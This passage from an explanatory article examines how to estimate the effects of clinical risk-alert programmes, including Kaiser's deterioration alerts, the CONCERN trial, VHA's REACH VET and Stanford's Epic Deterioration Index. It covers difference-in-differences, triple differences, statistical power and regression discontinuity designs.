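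Even the first score can change if the programme makes ward staff more vigilant in general. Suppose 1,000 patients would cross the threshold under usual care, and their overall mortality would be 20%, made up of 22.5% among 800 sicker patients and 10% among 200 milder ones. If better ward care stops the 200 milder patients from ever crossing, mortality among those who still cross is 22.5%, so the programme appears to raise mortality even though it harmed nobody. More frequent measurements could instead make mortality look lower by catching brief crossings in milder patients, though the Kaiser analysts found no important difference in how often staff took measurements.

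In a trial in five Saudi hospitals, called SCREEN, the share of patients who met the criteria for a sepsis alert differed a good deal between wards where staff could see the alerts and wards where they couldn't. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The alert, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, ran on all the wards from the start, but staff saw it only on wards where the display had been switched on. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, 14.6% of patients met the criteria on wards with visible alerts and 17.6% on wards with hidden ones. The visible alerts may have caused part of that gap, but the mix of patients also changed during the trial because of COVID-19. The main analysis compared all eligible patients, whether or not they had an alert,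 so a difference in who met the criteria couldn't bias it.

### What the log has to store

Running the alert invisibly, as SCREEN did, is the simplest way to get virtual alerts, because the system records them as they happen. Kaiser's analysts had to reconstruct theirs by recalculating the scores from stored patient data. They did not use the live scores because no hospital had any from before its own activation, and because moving the calculation between servers had changed the apparent threshold although the underlying risk stayed the same.

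To allow this kind of retrospective scoring, a log has to keep the model's inputs, the model version and the threshold in use at each moment. If it keeps only the alerts, an analyst can't tell who would have triggered one before the system was switched on. If it also keeps the scores, the analyst can apply a different threshold to them but can't calculate the scores this year's model would have given last year's patients, which requires the inputs and a working copy of the model, including the steps that prepare the data. The log should also record when the system was on, which patients were eligible and whether any rule suppressed repeated alerts.

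Each input needs a record of when it became available, which may be later than the time it describes. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports a dangerous result at 10:30. If the database lists the result at 8:00, the virtual alert will occur two and a half hours before a real system could have issued one. If follow-up in the group with live alerts starts at the alert, the analysis will count deaths during those hours only in the comparison group.

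### Randomising hospital units: the CONCERN trial

Researchers at Columbia University and partner hospitals tested a different warning system, CONCERN, in a randomised trial. It searches nurses' records for signs that they are worried about a patient, such as checking vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires it only every six. Every hour, the model uses the previous 24 hours of records to mark the patient green, yellow or red in the list nurses and physicians see when they log in.

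In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems to have the score or continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% on units with the score and 0.95% on the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. According to Liu's JournalFeed summary, the risk of dying in hospital at any given moment was 35.6% lower with the score. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that stays were more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, while patients were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care.

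Because the units were randomised, managers' judgements about which units were ready could not influence which ones got the score. Units with and without the score also ran at the same time, so a general fall in mortality would have affected both, and the result doesn't depend on a trend curve. The trial counted all eligible patients on each unit, whatever their scores, so the analysts didn't need virtual alerts.

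Even when the order of a rollout is randomised, as in SCREEN, the analysis must adjust for time, because patients with the intervention still tend to come later. In SCREEN, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. The alerts appeared to reduce mortality only after adjustment for the period, the ward and other differences, with a relative risk of 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93). The pandemic made this adjustment unusually important, since 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts. Kaiser would have needed its trend curve even if it had randomised the order of all 19 hospitals.

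In the CONCERN trial, many patients moved between units during their stay, so Rossetti and colleagues dropped a planned analysis by unit and analysed each hospital stay instead. Patients who spend time on both intervention and control units make the groups more alike, which tends to shrink the estimated effect. The trial's 60,893 stays also provide less information than the same number of individually randomised patients would, because the trial randomised only 74 units. If each unit had about 820 stays, and the outcomes of patients on the same unit had a correlation of just 0.01, the trial would be about as informative as one that randomised 6,600 patients individually.

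Kaiser's alerts avoided an estimated three deaths per 1,000 ward hospitalisations, and CONCERN's avoided four per 1,000 stays. This similarity only weakly supports the Kaiser result, because the CONCERN trial tested a different score and response, counted only deaths in hospital, and saw intensive care admissions rise, whereas Kaiser's fell. Other trials found less benefit. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial in which alerts to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but changed neither mortality nor intensive care admissions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, mention another trial, CoMET, in which simply displaying the risk to staff did not improve outcomes. They also note that CONCERN was tested largely where its developers had built it.

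How staff respond to the score may explain some of these differences. In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of 15 studies, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress that such evaluations measure the effect of a model together with the work organised around it. Kaiser's 0.84 reflects the score combined with remote nurses, rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, and staff training, so a hospital that installed only the score would have no reason to expect the same result.

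Kim and colleagues are trying to measure the effect of the software alone in four South Korean hospitals, where existing rapid-response teams use it without extra staff. The hospitals started using the software in random order, and the main analysis will compare patients who crossed the alert threshold before and after their hospital started, much as Kaiser's analysis did. The researchers expect results in 2027. There are only 24 ways to order four hospitals, so the estimate will again depend heavily on how well the analysts model changes over time.

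## Suicide prevention at the US Veterans Health Administration: a comparison across eras and risk tiers

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, switched on its suicide prevention programme at every facility within a few months. The evaluators therefore could not compare facilities that had the programme with facilities still waiting for it, as Kaiser could with its hospital alerts, and had to take their comparison group from an earlier period.

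Each month the programme, REACH VET, calculates a risk score for every patient who has used VHA care in the previous two years. The model uses 61 variables, including diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and recent hospital use. The programme ranks patients by predicted risk at each of about 140 facilities and flags the top 0.1%, rather than everyone above a fixed score. It flags roughly 6,500 veterans a month across all facilities.

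The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what happens after the model flags a veteran in *Veteran Suicide* (2022). A coordinator at the facility notifies a clinician, who reviews the veteran's record for gaps in care, contacts the veteran and offers extra help, such as mental health appointments. The clinician has to take these steps only the first time the model flags someone. Between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% of flags were repeats.

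### Why flagged patients improve anyway

The model's inputs include whether the patient attempted suicide, visited an emergency department or left a psychiatric ward in the past month. A veteran who enters the top tier has often just had an unusually bad month, and the following months tend to be better with or without outreach. This is regression to the mean, in which a group selected for extreme values on one measurement is usually closer to average on the next.

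*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports costs for a health insurer's members with heart or lung disease at a time when no programme for these diseases was running. The most expensive fifth in one year cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 the next. Costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

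For a normally distributed measurement, the expected fall is

C × σ × (1 − ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and C is how far the selected group's average lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. For the top fifth, C is 1.4. In Linden's simulation, costs had a standard deviation of $1,350, so the top fifth's costs fell by $1,417 when the correlation was 0.25 and by $472 when it was 0.75.

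The fall is larger for a more extreme group. If the suicide risk scores were normally distributed, C would be about 3.4 for the top 0.1% and 2.9 for patients ranked between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%. Patients just below the threshold would therefore also improve, but by less, so subtracting their improvement would remove only part of the fall.

### The triple difference

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied patients in both of these tiers during the programme (March 2017 to December 2018) and in an earlier era (March 2014 to December 2015). They scored patients from the earlier era retrospectively, as Kaiser's analysts had done. The four groups, one for each tier in each era, contained 173,313 people, including 40,816 whom REACH VET flagged and 36,604 whom it would have flagged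 in the earlier era.

For each person, the researchers compared the six months after entering the tier with the six months before. These are the changes in the percentage of people with a documented suicide attempt:

| | Top tier (0.1%) | Next tier (0.3% to 0.1%) | Top minus next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme era | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Earlier era | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

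A simple before-and-after comparison would credit REACH VET with the whole 10-point fall, although the top tier's figure fell by 7 points when there was no programme. Subtracting the next tier's change from the top tier's gives a difference-in-differences, the method used earlier for hospitals A and B. In the programme era it gives −6 points. The same subtraction gives −4 points in the earlier era, when the true effect had to be zero. The triple difference removes that as well:

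[(−10) − (−4)] − [(−7) − (−3)] = −6 − (−4) = −2 points.

In the regression model, this is the coefficient on the product of three yes-or-no variables: after flagging, programme era and top tier.

However, McCarthy and colleagues emphasise a reduction of 5 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 6), after adjusting for age and sex. It is odd that the adjustment more than doubles the estimate, because the design compares each person with their own recent past, and age and sex hardly change in that time. In an ordinary linear model, the adjustment would make no difference. The researchers used binomial models for yes-or-no outcomes and converted the results into percentage points, which may have caused the gap, but they don't explain it. The adjustment also raises the estimate for another yes-or-no outcome, whether veterans got a new safety plan for coping with a crisis, from 3.6 points to 7.7.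 Without an explanation, the unadjusted reduction of 2 points is the safer figure for suicide attempts.

Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits than expected from the comparison across eras and risk tiers. The National Institute of Mental Health, whose scientists helped develop the model, summarised the results under the title *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*.

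These figures measure the effect of being flagged, whether or not anyone reached the veteran. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans and reached 32%. In December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%.

### Trends before flagging

A difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The triple difference relaxes this assumption. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) explains that the groups may follow different trends as long as the difference between those trends is stable. For REACH VET, the top tier may regress further than the next tier, but without the programme the gap between their changes would have to be the same in both eras.

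McCarthy and colleagues checked the trends over the four six-month periods before flagging. Every outcome except those about appointments failed the ordinary parallel-trends test, and the researchers took this as a reason to use the triple difference. That failure doesn't show that the triple difference is valid, though, and when they tested it, significant trends remained for the same outcomes, including suicide attempts.

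The researchers describe the remaining trends as close to zero, but a trend that is small relative to a 10-point fall can matter a good deal when the estimated effect is 2 points. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that a triple difference can remain biased when different comparisons have different sources of non-parallel trends. This could easily happen here, since the eras are about three years apart and VHA introduced standardised suicide screening for all its patients in 2018, during the programme era.

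Adjusting for personal characteristics may not solve the problem. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that if trends are stable only among people of the same age and sex, for instance, subtracting one adjusted difference-in-differences from another can severely bias the result, because it averages over the wrong mix of people. They propose doubly robust estimators that average over the treated group.

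The programme may also have affected patients in the next tier, just as Kaiser's could have affected patients who never triggered an alert. *Three's a crowd* (2026) handles such spillovers by adding a "pure control" group that the treatment can't affect. VHA could use patients ranked well below the top 0.3% as this group, although they would regress toward the mean much less.

### Suicide deaths and statistical power

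All the veterans were alive when they were flagged, so mortality before flagging cannot be subtracted as a baseline. McCarthy and colleagues instead compared mortality between the two tiers over the six months after flagging, then compared that difference between eras. Cause-of-death data were available only for veterans flagged up to June 2018.

| | Suicides in the top tier | Suicides in the next tier | Top minus next |
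|---|---|---|---|
| Programme era | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) | 0.12 points |
| Earlier era | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) | 0.07 points |

The gap was 0.05 points wider with the programme, or 0.07 after adjustment (−0.06 to 0.19), so the study found no association between the programme and suicide. It also found no association with death from any cause.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the programme era to June 2021 and the follow-up to two years. With 266,246 observations, it again found no association between the programme and suicide, other external causes of death or overall mortality. Each era's hazard ratio for suicide compares the top tier with the next tier, and the estimated effect is the programme era's ratio divided by the earlier era's.

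| Follow-up | Earlier era | Programme era | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, and the estimates come from partly different people, because only 178,048 observations were available for the 24-month analysis. The estimates therefore do not establish that the programme first increases suicides and later prevents them. Anyone in the earlier era who entered the top tier after about February 2015 was still in the 24-month follow-up when REACH VET started, so the analysts had to either exclude these people or accept that the programme might flag some of the comparison group.

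Suicide is rare even among flagged veterans, which limits the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Power for a rare outcome depends mainly on the number of events. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs roughly 1,500 suicides in each for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. At the top tier's six-month rate of 0.28%, each group would need more than 500,000 people. Dent and colleagues' data included 566 suicides within six months across all four groups.

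They estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months. Even that may be too few, because a difference-in-differences combines the sampling errors of four groups. Their 12-month interval implies a standard error of about 0.147 for the logarithm of the hazard ratio. Detecting a 10% reduction with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.038, which would take about 15 times as much data, or 3.8 million observations with the same mix of groups. The smallest reduction that the existing data had an 80% chance of detecting was about a third.

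The lack of a significant effect on suicide is therefore weak evidence that REACH VET doesn't work. The 12-month interval is the least favourable to the programme and excludes reductions larger than 6%, but the 24-month interval includes reductions of up to 32%.

### Controls removed when their risk rose

McCarthy and colleagues excluded people from the next tier if they entered the top tier within the following six months. This kept flagged veterans out of the comparison group, but it selected controls based on what happened to them later, as choosing never-treated controls does. A next-tier veteran who died in the second month stayed in the data because they could no longer enter the top tier, while one who survived and got worse could enter it and be removed. This inflates the next tier's mortality and makes the top tier look safer than it is relative to the next tier.

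Neither evaluation discusses this bias, so we have to infer its likely effect from the published design. The researchers applied the same exclusion in the earlier era, which may or may not cancel the bias. Suppose each tier starts with 1,000 people, 3% of each tier die within six months, and the programme has no effect. For simplicity, suppose nobody dies after moving from the next tier to the top one.

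| | Measured next-tier mortality | Top-tier mortality | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier era, 300 excluded | 30/700 = 4.3% | 3.0% | −1.3 points | 0.70 |
| Programme era, 300 excluded | 30/700 = 4.3% | 3.0% | −1.3 points | 0.70 |
| Programme era, 350 excluded | 30/650 = 4.6% | 3.0% | −1.6 points | 0.65 |
| Programme era, 300 excluded, all mortality a fifth higher | 36/700 = 5.1% | 3.6% | −1.5 points | 0.70 |

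If the exclusion removes the same share of people in both eras and mortality is otherwise unchanged, the bias cancels. If it removes 350 people instead of 300 in the programme era, a programme with no effect appears to reduce mortality by 7% (0.65/0.70 = 0.93), nearly as large as the 10% effect the researchers want to detect. If mortality is higher in the programme era, the bias still cancels in a comparison of ratios, like Dent and colleagues', but not in a comparison of percentage points, like McCarthy and colleagues'.

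The group sizes suggest that the shares may have differed. The earlier era had 1.29 next-tier veterans for every top-tier veteran, and the programme era had 1.20. If additional exclusions caused the whole change, the next tier shrank by about 7%, as in the third row. The programme itself could contribute to this, because the top tier always contains 0.1% of patients. If outreach lowers the scores of flagged veterans, others move up to take their places. But the ratio could also have changed for other reasons, such as differences in how long people stayed in each tier.

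More exclusions in the programme era would make REACH VET look better at preventing deaths, so they can't explain why the evaluation found no benefit. For suicide attempts, the bias probably makes the programme look worse. An attempt raises the next month's score and may move a next-tier veteran into the top tier, which removes that attempt from the comparison group and exaggerates the group's improvement. Keeping everyone in the tier they first entered would avoid both biases, but the comparison group would then include some veterans whom the programme later flagged.

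### Why attempts fell and deaths did not

Low statistical power alone could explain the different results. Dent and colleagues also point out that, compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men, have more physical illness and use more lethal methods, so REACH VET may help them less.

According to *Responses to Traumatic Brain Injury Screening Questions and Suicide Attempts*, VHA clinicians file a report when they become aware of a suicide attempt, so the attempt figures may also miss attempts that veterans never mention. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, notes that reports from VHA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VHA care. The mortality analyses avoid this problem by using national death records, but no equivalent record exists for attempts.

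McCarthy and colleagues argue that closer attention to flagged veterans may lead staff to record more of these veterans' suicide attempts, which would make the study underestimate the benefit. This is plausible for attempts after flagging. Better recording before flagging would make the study overestimate the benefit, because a recorded attempt raises the risk score. The top tier would then contain more people with a recent recorded attempt, so its figures would start higher and could fall more.

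A general increase in recording could produce the raw result even if the programme had no benefit. Suppose staff recorded 40% more attempts in the programme era, in both tiers and both before and after flagging. The earlier era's falls of 7 and 3 points would become 9.8 and 4.2, which round to the published 10 and 4. The triple difference would be −1.6 points, which rounds to the published −2. An actual 40% increase in attempts would have the same effect. The evaluation doesn't show that either happened, but the 2018 screening policy makes some increase in recording likely. The adjusted estimate may be less vulnerable to this problem if its model compares proportional changes.

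A rise in recorded suicide attempts can be a measure of success. *Reducing suicides in mental healthcare* describes a Dutch suicide prevention programme that aimed to increase the number of attempts institutions registered, because clinicians were missing so many.

A randomised evaluation would avoid most of these difficulties but would still need a very large sample to detect a change in suicides. VHA has already run one for a similar programme, which uses risk scores to select patients taking opioids for review by a team of specialists. VHA randomised when each medical centre had to extend the reviews to more patients. *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2023) found lower all-cause mortality among the patients selected for mandatory review. GAO reports that VHA has also proposed randomising individual patients in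 a revised version of REACH VET aimed at veterans who are losing contact with care.

VHA replaced the model in June 2025, so both published evaluations are of the old one. A US funding law passed later that year encourages the department to use predictive models for suicide prevention, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). If VHA extended outreach to the next risk tier, it could randomise the order in which facilities started, as it did with the opioid reviews.

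## Stanford's deterioration alerts: comparing patients on either side of the threshold

REACH VET flags every veteran in the top 0.1% and nobody below, so its evaluators had no unflagged veterans of the same rank to compare with the flagged ones. Any system that strictly follows its trigger threshold has this lack of overlap. If the subscription company's software emailed a discount to every account scoring 0.3 or above and to no others, no account that received the discount could be matched with one that had the same score but didn't receive it.

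The propensity score is then 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the doubly robust formula requires dividing by zero. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) separates deterministic failures of overlap, such as a treatment that is illegal for some patients, from practical ones, where a subgroup happens to contain few examples of a treatment. More data can fix a practical failure, but the company's failure is deterministic, and ten more years of logs would still contain no match. A regression model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from low-scoring accounts to high-scoring ones, but *Incremental causal effects* (2021) warns that this merely trades high variance for high bias.

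Matching is possible when staff can depart from the rule, as Massey's support team can, but staff have reasons for their exceptions. Suppose 100 patients score well above an alert threshold and clinicians respond to 95 of them. The other five may be dying patients who have declined intensive care, or healthy ones whose sensor slipped off, and matching would use these five as controls for the 95. If clinicians had responded to only 50 because the ward was busy, the other 50 would be much better controls. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, add that treatment probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 as the algorithm improves. Matching therefore gets harder, and the remaining exceptions may increasingly be due to things the log doesn't record.

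### The jump at the threshold

Regression discontinuity makes use of the strict rule by comparing units just above and just below the trigger threshold. A patient who scores 65.1 probably differs little from one who scores 64.9, since a slightly different blood pressure reading could have reversed their order, but with a threshold of 65 only the first triggers an alert. If S is the score and c is the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

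E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s].

The right-hand side is the average outcome as scores approach c from above, minus the average as they approach c from below. The equation requires continuity, meaning that the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) both change smoothly with the score around c. Risk can rise steeply with the score as long as nothing except the alert makes it jump at the threshold. Continuity would fail if the hospital also moved patients to a better-staffed ward at 65, or if nurses could precisely control which side of the threshold a score fell on.

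Few patients score almost exactly 65, so the analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side and compares the two lines at the threshold. Suppose that without alerts the risk of an emergency rises by one percentage point per point of score and reaches 25% at 65, and that an alert cuts it by 7 percentage points. If patients are spread evenly over the scores, those between 60 and 65 have an average risk of 22.5%, and those between 65 and 70 have an average risk of 20.5%. Comparing these averages suggests that alerts cut risk by only 2 percentage points, because the alerted patients were sicker to begin with. The fitted lines reach 25% and 18% at the threshold, which gives the correct reduction of 7 percentage points.

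The bandwidth is the maximum distance from the threshold at which patients are included in the analysis. A narrow bandwidth leaves few patients and an imprecise estimate, while a wide one includes patients far from the threshold, where a straight line may fit badly. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, recommend letting software choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. However, an ordinary 95% interval at that bandwidth contains the true effect only about 80% of the time, because the lines still fit imperfectly. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore recommend "robust" intervals, which shift the estimate to correct for this error and widen the margin to allow for the correction.

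Analysts usually check for bunching, an abrupt change at the threshold in the number of units with each score, which may mean that someone is manipulating scores. They also rerun the analysis on characteristics that the treatment can't have changed, such as age, where a jump would suggest that the two sides aren't comparable. Neither check is conclusive. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), the absence of bunching is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid design. If staff moved 20 patients above the threshold and 20 others below it, the counts would look normal. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) proposes a new bunching test but states that the continuity assumption itself can't be tested.

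When people don't always follow a treatment rule, crossing its threshold raises the probability of treatment by less than 100 percentage points. The "fuzzy" version of the design divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of treatment. Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate it with a South African HIV programme that offered immediate drug treatment to patients with a count below 350 for a certain type of immune cell. Falling just below 350 raised the share of patients who started treatment by 21 percentage points and the share who stayed in care by 14. The estimated effect of starting treatment on staying in care is 0.14/0.21, or 67 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 34 to 100.

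That figure applies only to patients near 350 who started treatment because of their count. It is also valid only if a low count affects whether patients stay in care solely by leading them to start treatment. Cattaneo and colleagues doubt this, because a doctor who sees a low count may also order more tests or talk to the patient differently.

### Fewer escalations, but no fewer deaths

Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic Systems' medical records software. Every 15 minutes, a logistic regression turned 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. When a score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were asked to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and agree on a plan. The system applied the threshold strictly, but clinicians' responses were less consistent.

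*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford chose the threshold after testing the score on 6,232 hospital stays. At a threshold of 65, about one in five flagged patients went on to need a rapid-response team or intensive care 6 to 18 hours later, and the flags caught about one in five such events. The score isn't especially accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* found that, across 362,926 hospital encounters, it did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate by hand.

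*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the alerts in four general medical units. Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 patients were in a unit with live alerts, but the main estimate uses only the 963 whose scores were within 7 points of the threshold.

| Outcome during the hospital stay | Effect at the threshold, percentage points | 95% interval |
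|---|---|---|
| Escalation (rapid-response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Intensive care transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The reduction in escalations is large but imprecise. The software chose a bandwidth of 6.09 points, which gave an estimate of −11.9. The researchers thought an outlier had influenced that choice and used 7 instead. They found a reduction at every bandwidth from 1 to 15, but beyond 9 the intervals included zero. The published intervals are also centred exactly on the estimates, which suggests that they are ordinary rather than robust intervals. If so, they are probably too narrow, and the one that ends at −0.8 would include zero if it were slightly wider.

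The study found no reduction in deaths, though the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Staff also partly decide whether a patient's care is escalated. The checklist asks about "code status" (whether the patient wants resuscitation). If an alert prompts a conversation in which a dying patient declines intensive care, that patient may die without an escalation and be counted as a success. This could help explain why the estimated benefit is smaller when the outcome includes death, although the two estimates also use different bandwidths.

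Clinicians could judge an alert irrelevant, so the estimate is the effect of sending an alert, whatever they did next. Dividing it by the jump in documented team meetings at the threshold would give a fuzzy regression discontinuity estimate of the effect of a meeting, but only if alerts affected outcomes solely through those meetings. That assumption would fail if, for example, a nurse read an alert and checked the patient without documenting a meeting.

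The design also can't measure how the alert system affects patients on both sides of the threshold. If nurses come to rely on the system and watch patients without alerts less closely, patients at 64 will do worse and the jump at 65 will grow. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, found a similar effect in a Malawian experiment that paid pupils for scoring in the top 15% of an exam. Regression discontinuity suggested that receiving the money improved later test scores. But the existence of the threshold lowered scores by more than twice as much, perhaps because it discouraged pupils, so the programme's overall effect was negative. Kaiser's evaluators could check whether the system affected patients who never triggered an alert because they also had data from hospitals without it.

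Even without such side effects, the result applies only to patients with scores near the threshold of 65. Of the 771 patients who reached the threshold, 421 scored more than 7 points above it. Their deterioration may have been obvious without an alert, as Gallo and colleagues point out, so the effect on the treated could be smaller than 10.4 percentage points.

### The highest score of the stay

Each Stanford patient got a new score every 15 minutes, but regression discontinuity needs one score per patient. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the stay, ignoring scores after an escalation or death. A patient whose score peaked at 64 was just below the threshold, and one whose score peaked at 66 was just above it.

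A patient's maximum score depends on how long they stay. A two-day stay produces about 190 scores and a ten-day stay about 960, so longer stays give patients many more chances to reach 65. The median stay was 9.2 days among patients who reached the threshold and 3.8 days among the rest. Escalations also affect the maximum. A patient whose score is climbing but who needs intensive care when it is at 62 counts as below the threshold. Patients above the threshold must have avoided escalation until they reached it, a period that resembles immortal time.

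Neither problem creates a jump at 65 by itself, because longer stays and early escalations change the maximum as smoothly there as at 55 or 75. If the alerts had no effect on anything, the design would correctly find none. But an alert can change a patient's later scores, and it then helps determine which patients count as just above the threshold.

Suppose alerts prevent no escalations. Of 100 patients who would peak just above 65 with or without an alert, 30 have an escalation, the same rate as among patients who peak just below the threshold. Another 50 would have climbed to 75 and recovered without an escalation, but after the alert they get oxygen and peak at 66. The group just above the threshold now has 30 escalations among 150 patients, a rate of 20%, so the alert appears to reduce the escalation rate by 10 percentage points. If 25 of those 50 patients have an escalation instead,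 the rate is 37% and the alert appears harmful.

Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts could have lowered patients' maximum scores, but expect this to bias the result towards no effect. In the example, the direction of the bias depends on which patients' scores the alert holds down. They found no bunching, which is somewhat reassuring because a bias large enough to explain the whole 10.4 points would probably require visible bunching above 65. A smaller bias could go unnoticed among 963 patients.

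Their other checks are less informative about this problem. Among patients who peaked just above 65, the peak came almost as soon as they crossed the threshold, but that would also happen if the alert had stopped the score from rising. A placebo analysis of 1,731 patients whose scores staff couldn't see found a difference of 2.7 points (−3.7 to 9.1) in the other direction. This makes it unlikely that some general feature of the score caused the result. But hidden scores can't change treatment, so the analysis couldn't detect a bias that arises only when alerts are live. Comparing how many patients peaked at each score before and after the launch would be more informative.

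A simpler design would use one score from before any alert, such as the score exactly 24 hours after admission, and count escalations from then on. Some patients just below 65 at that time would trigger an alert later, so the design would be fuzzy.

*Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) extends this idea to repeated scores. It defines the effect as the change in total outcomes divided by the change in total treatments when the threshold moves slightly. In principle, the analyst compares patients just above and just below the threshold each time they are scored, and follows their later outcomes and treatments. Suppose that, over the rest of the stay, patients just above the threshold have 3 fewer escalations and 60 more alerts per 100 patients than those just below. The effect is then −3/60, or 5 fewer escalations per 100 extra alerts.

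The method requires some random variation in each new score, given the patient's history. It would also be imprecise if nearly everyone just below the threshold of 65 crossed it within the hour, because there would be almost no extra alerts. Ghosh and Wager demonstrated the method on simulated data from glucose monitors. A hospital can use the result to decide whether lowering the threshold slightly would be worth the extra alerts, but not whether to have alerts at all.

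### When the threshold or the model changes

Hospitals also change their thresholds and models. Raising a threshold from 10% to 15% creates some overlap, because a patient with a 12% risk would get treatment before the change but not after. Replacing the model is harder to handle, because the old and new models may give the same 12% score to quite different patients. If the updates depend on earlier patients' outcomes, treating one patient can also change who gets treatment later.

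In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this with counterfactual risks, the scores a patient would have had under the model and threshold used for other patients. The analyst estimates the effect at the current threshold as follows.

1. Recalculate every past patient's score under each version of the model, and subtract the threshold in use at the time. A patient who scored 0.12 when the threshold was 0.10 gets +0.02 for that version and −0.03 for a later version with the same model and a threshold of 0.15.
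2. Reduce this list to a few numbers. The analyst keeps the score from the current version and summarises whatever the older versions add to it using principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping variables with a few combinations. If the model has changed only once, two numbers per patient are enough.
3. Fit a model of the outcome, with one smooth curve in the current score for treated patients and another for untreated patients, adjusting both for the summary of older versions.
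4. Use the fitted model to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.
5. Average the differences between the two predictions, giving the most weight to patients whose current score is close to the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on simulated patients based on a US health survey. In one simulation, a clinic initially referred patients to a heart disease prevention programme if their ten-year risk was above 10%. After the first 400 patients, it adjusted the threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, which raised it to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised the probability of attending by 0.240 (95% interval 0.193 to 0.288). The true effect was 0.247.

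The method was less accurate when the model changed. With regular recalibration of the model, the method estimated the effect on heart disease and strokes at 0.132, while the true effect was 0.090. When the researchers removed race and gender from the model, the estimate was 0.128 and the true effect was the same. Both intervals contained the true value, but the estimates were more than 40% too high.

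Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method had less error than four alternatives, including a doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator was at a disadvantage because its models left out the risk score, sex and race, and used only risk factors such as age and cholesterol. The simulated outcomes depended on the original score, which includes sex and race. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues didn't test a doubly robust estimator that adjusts for the score in use when each patient was assessed.

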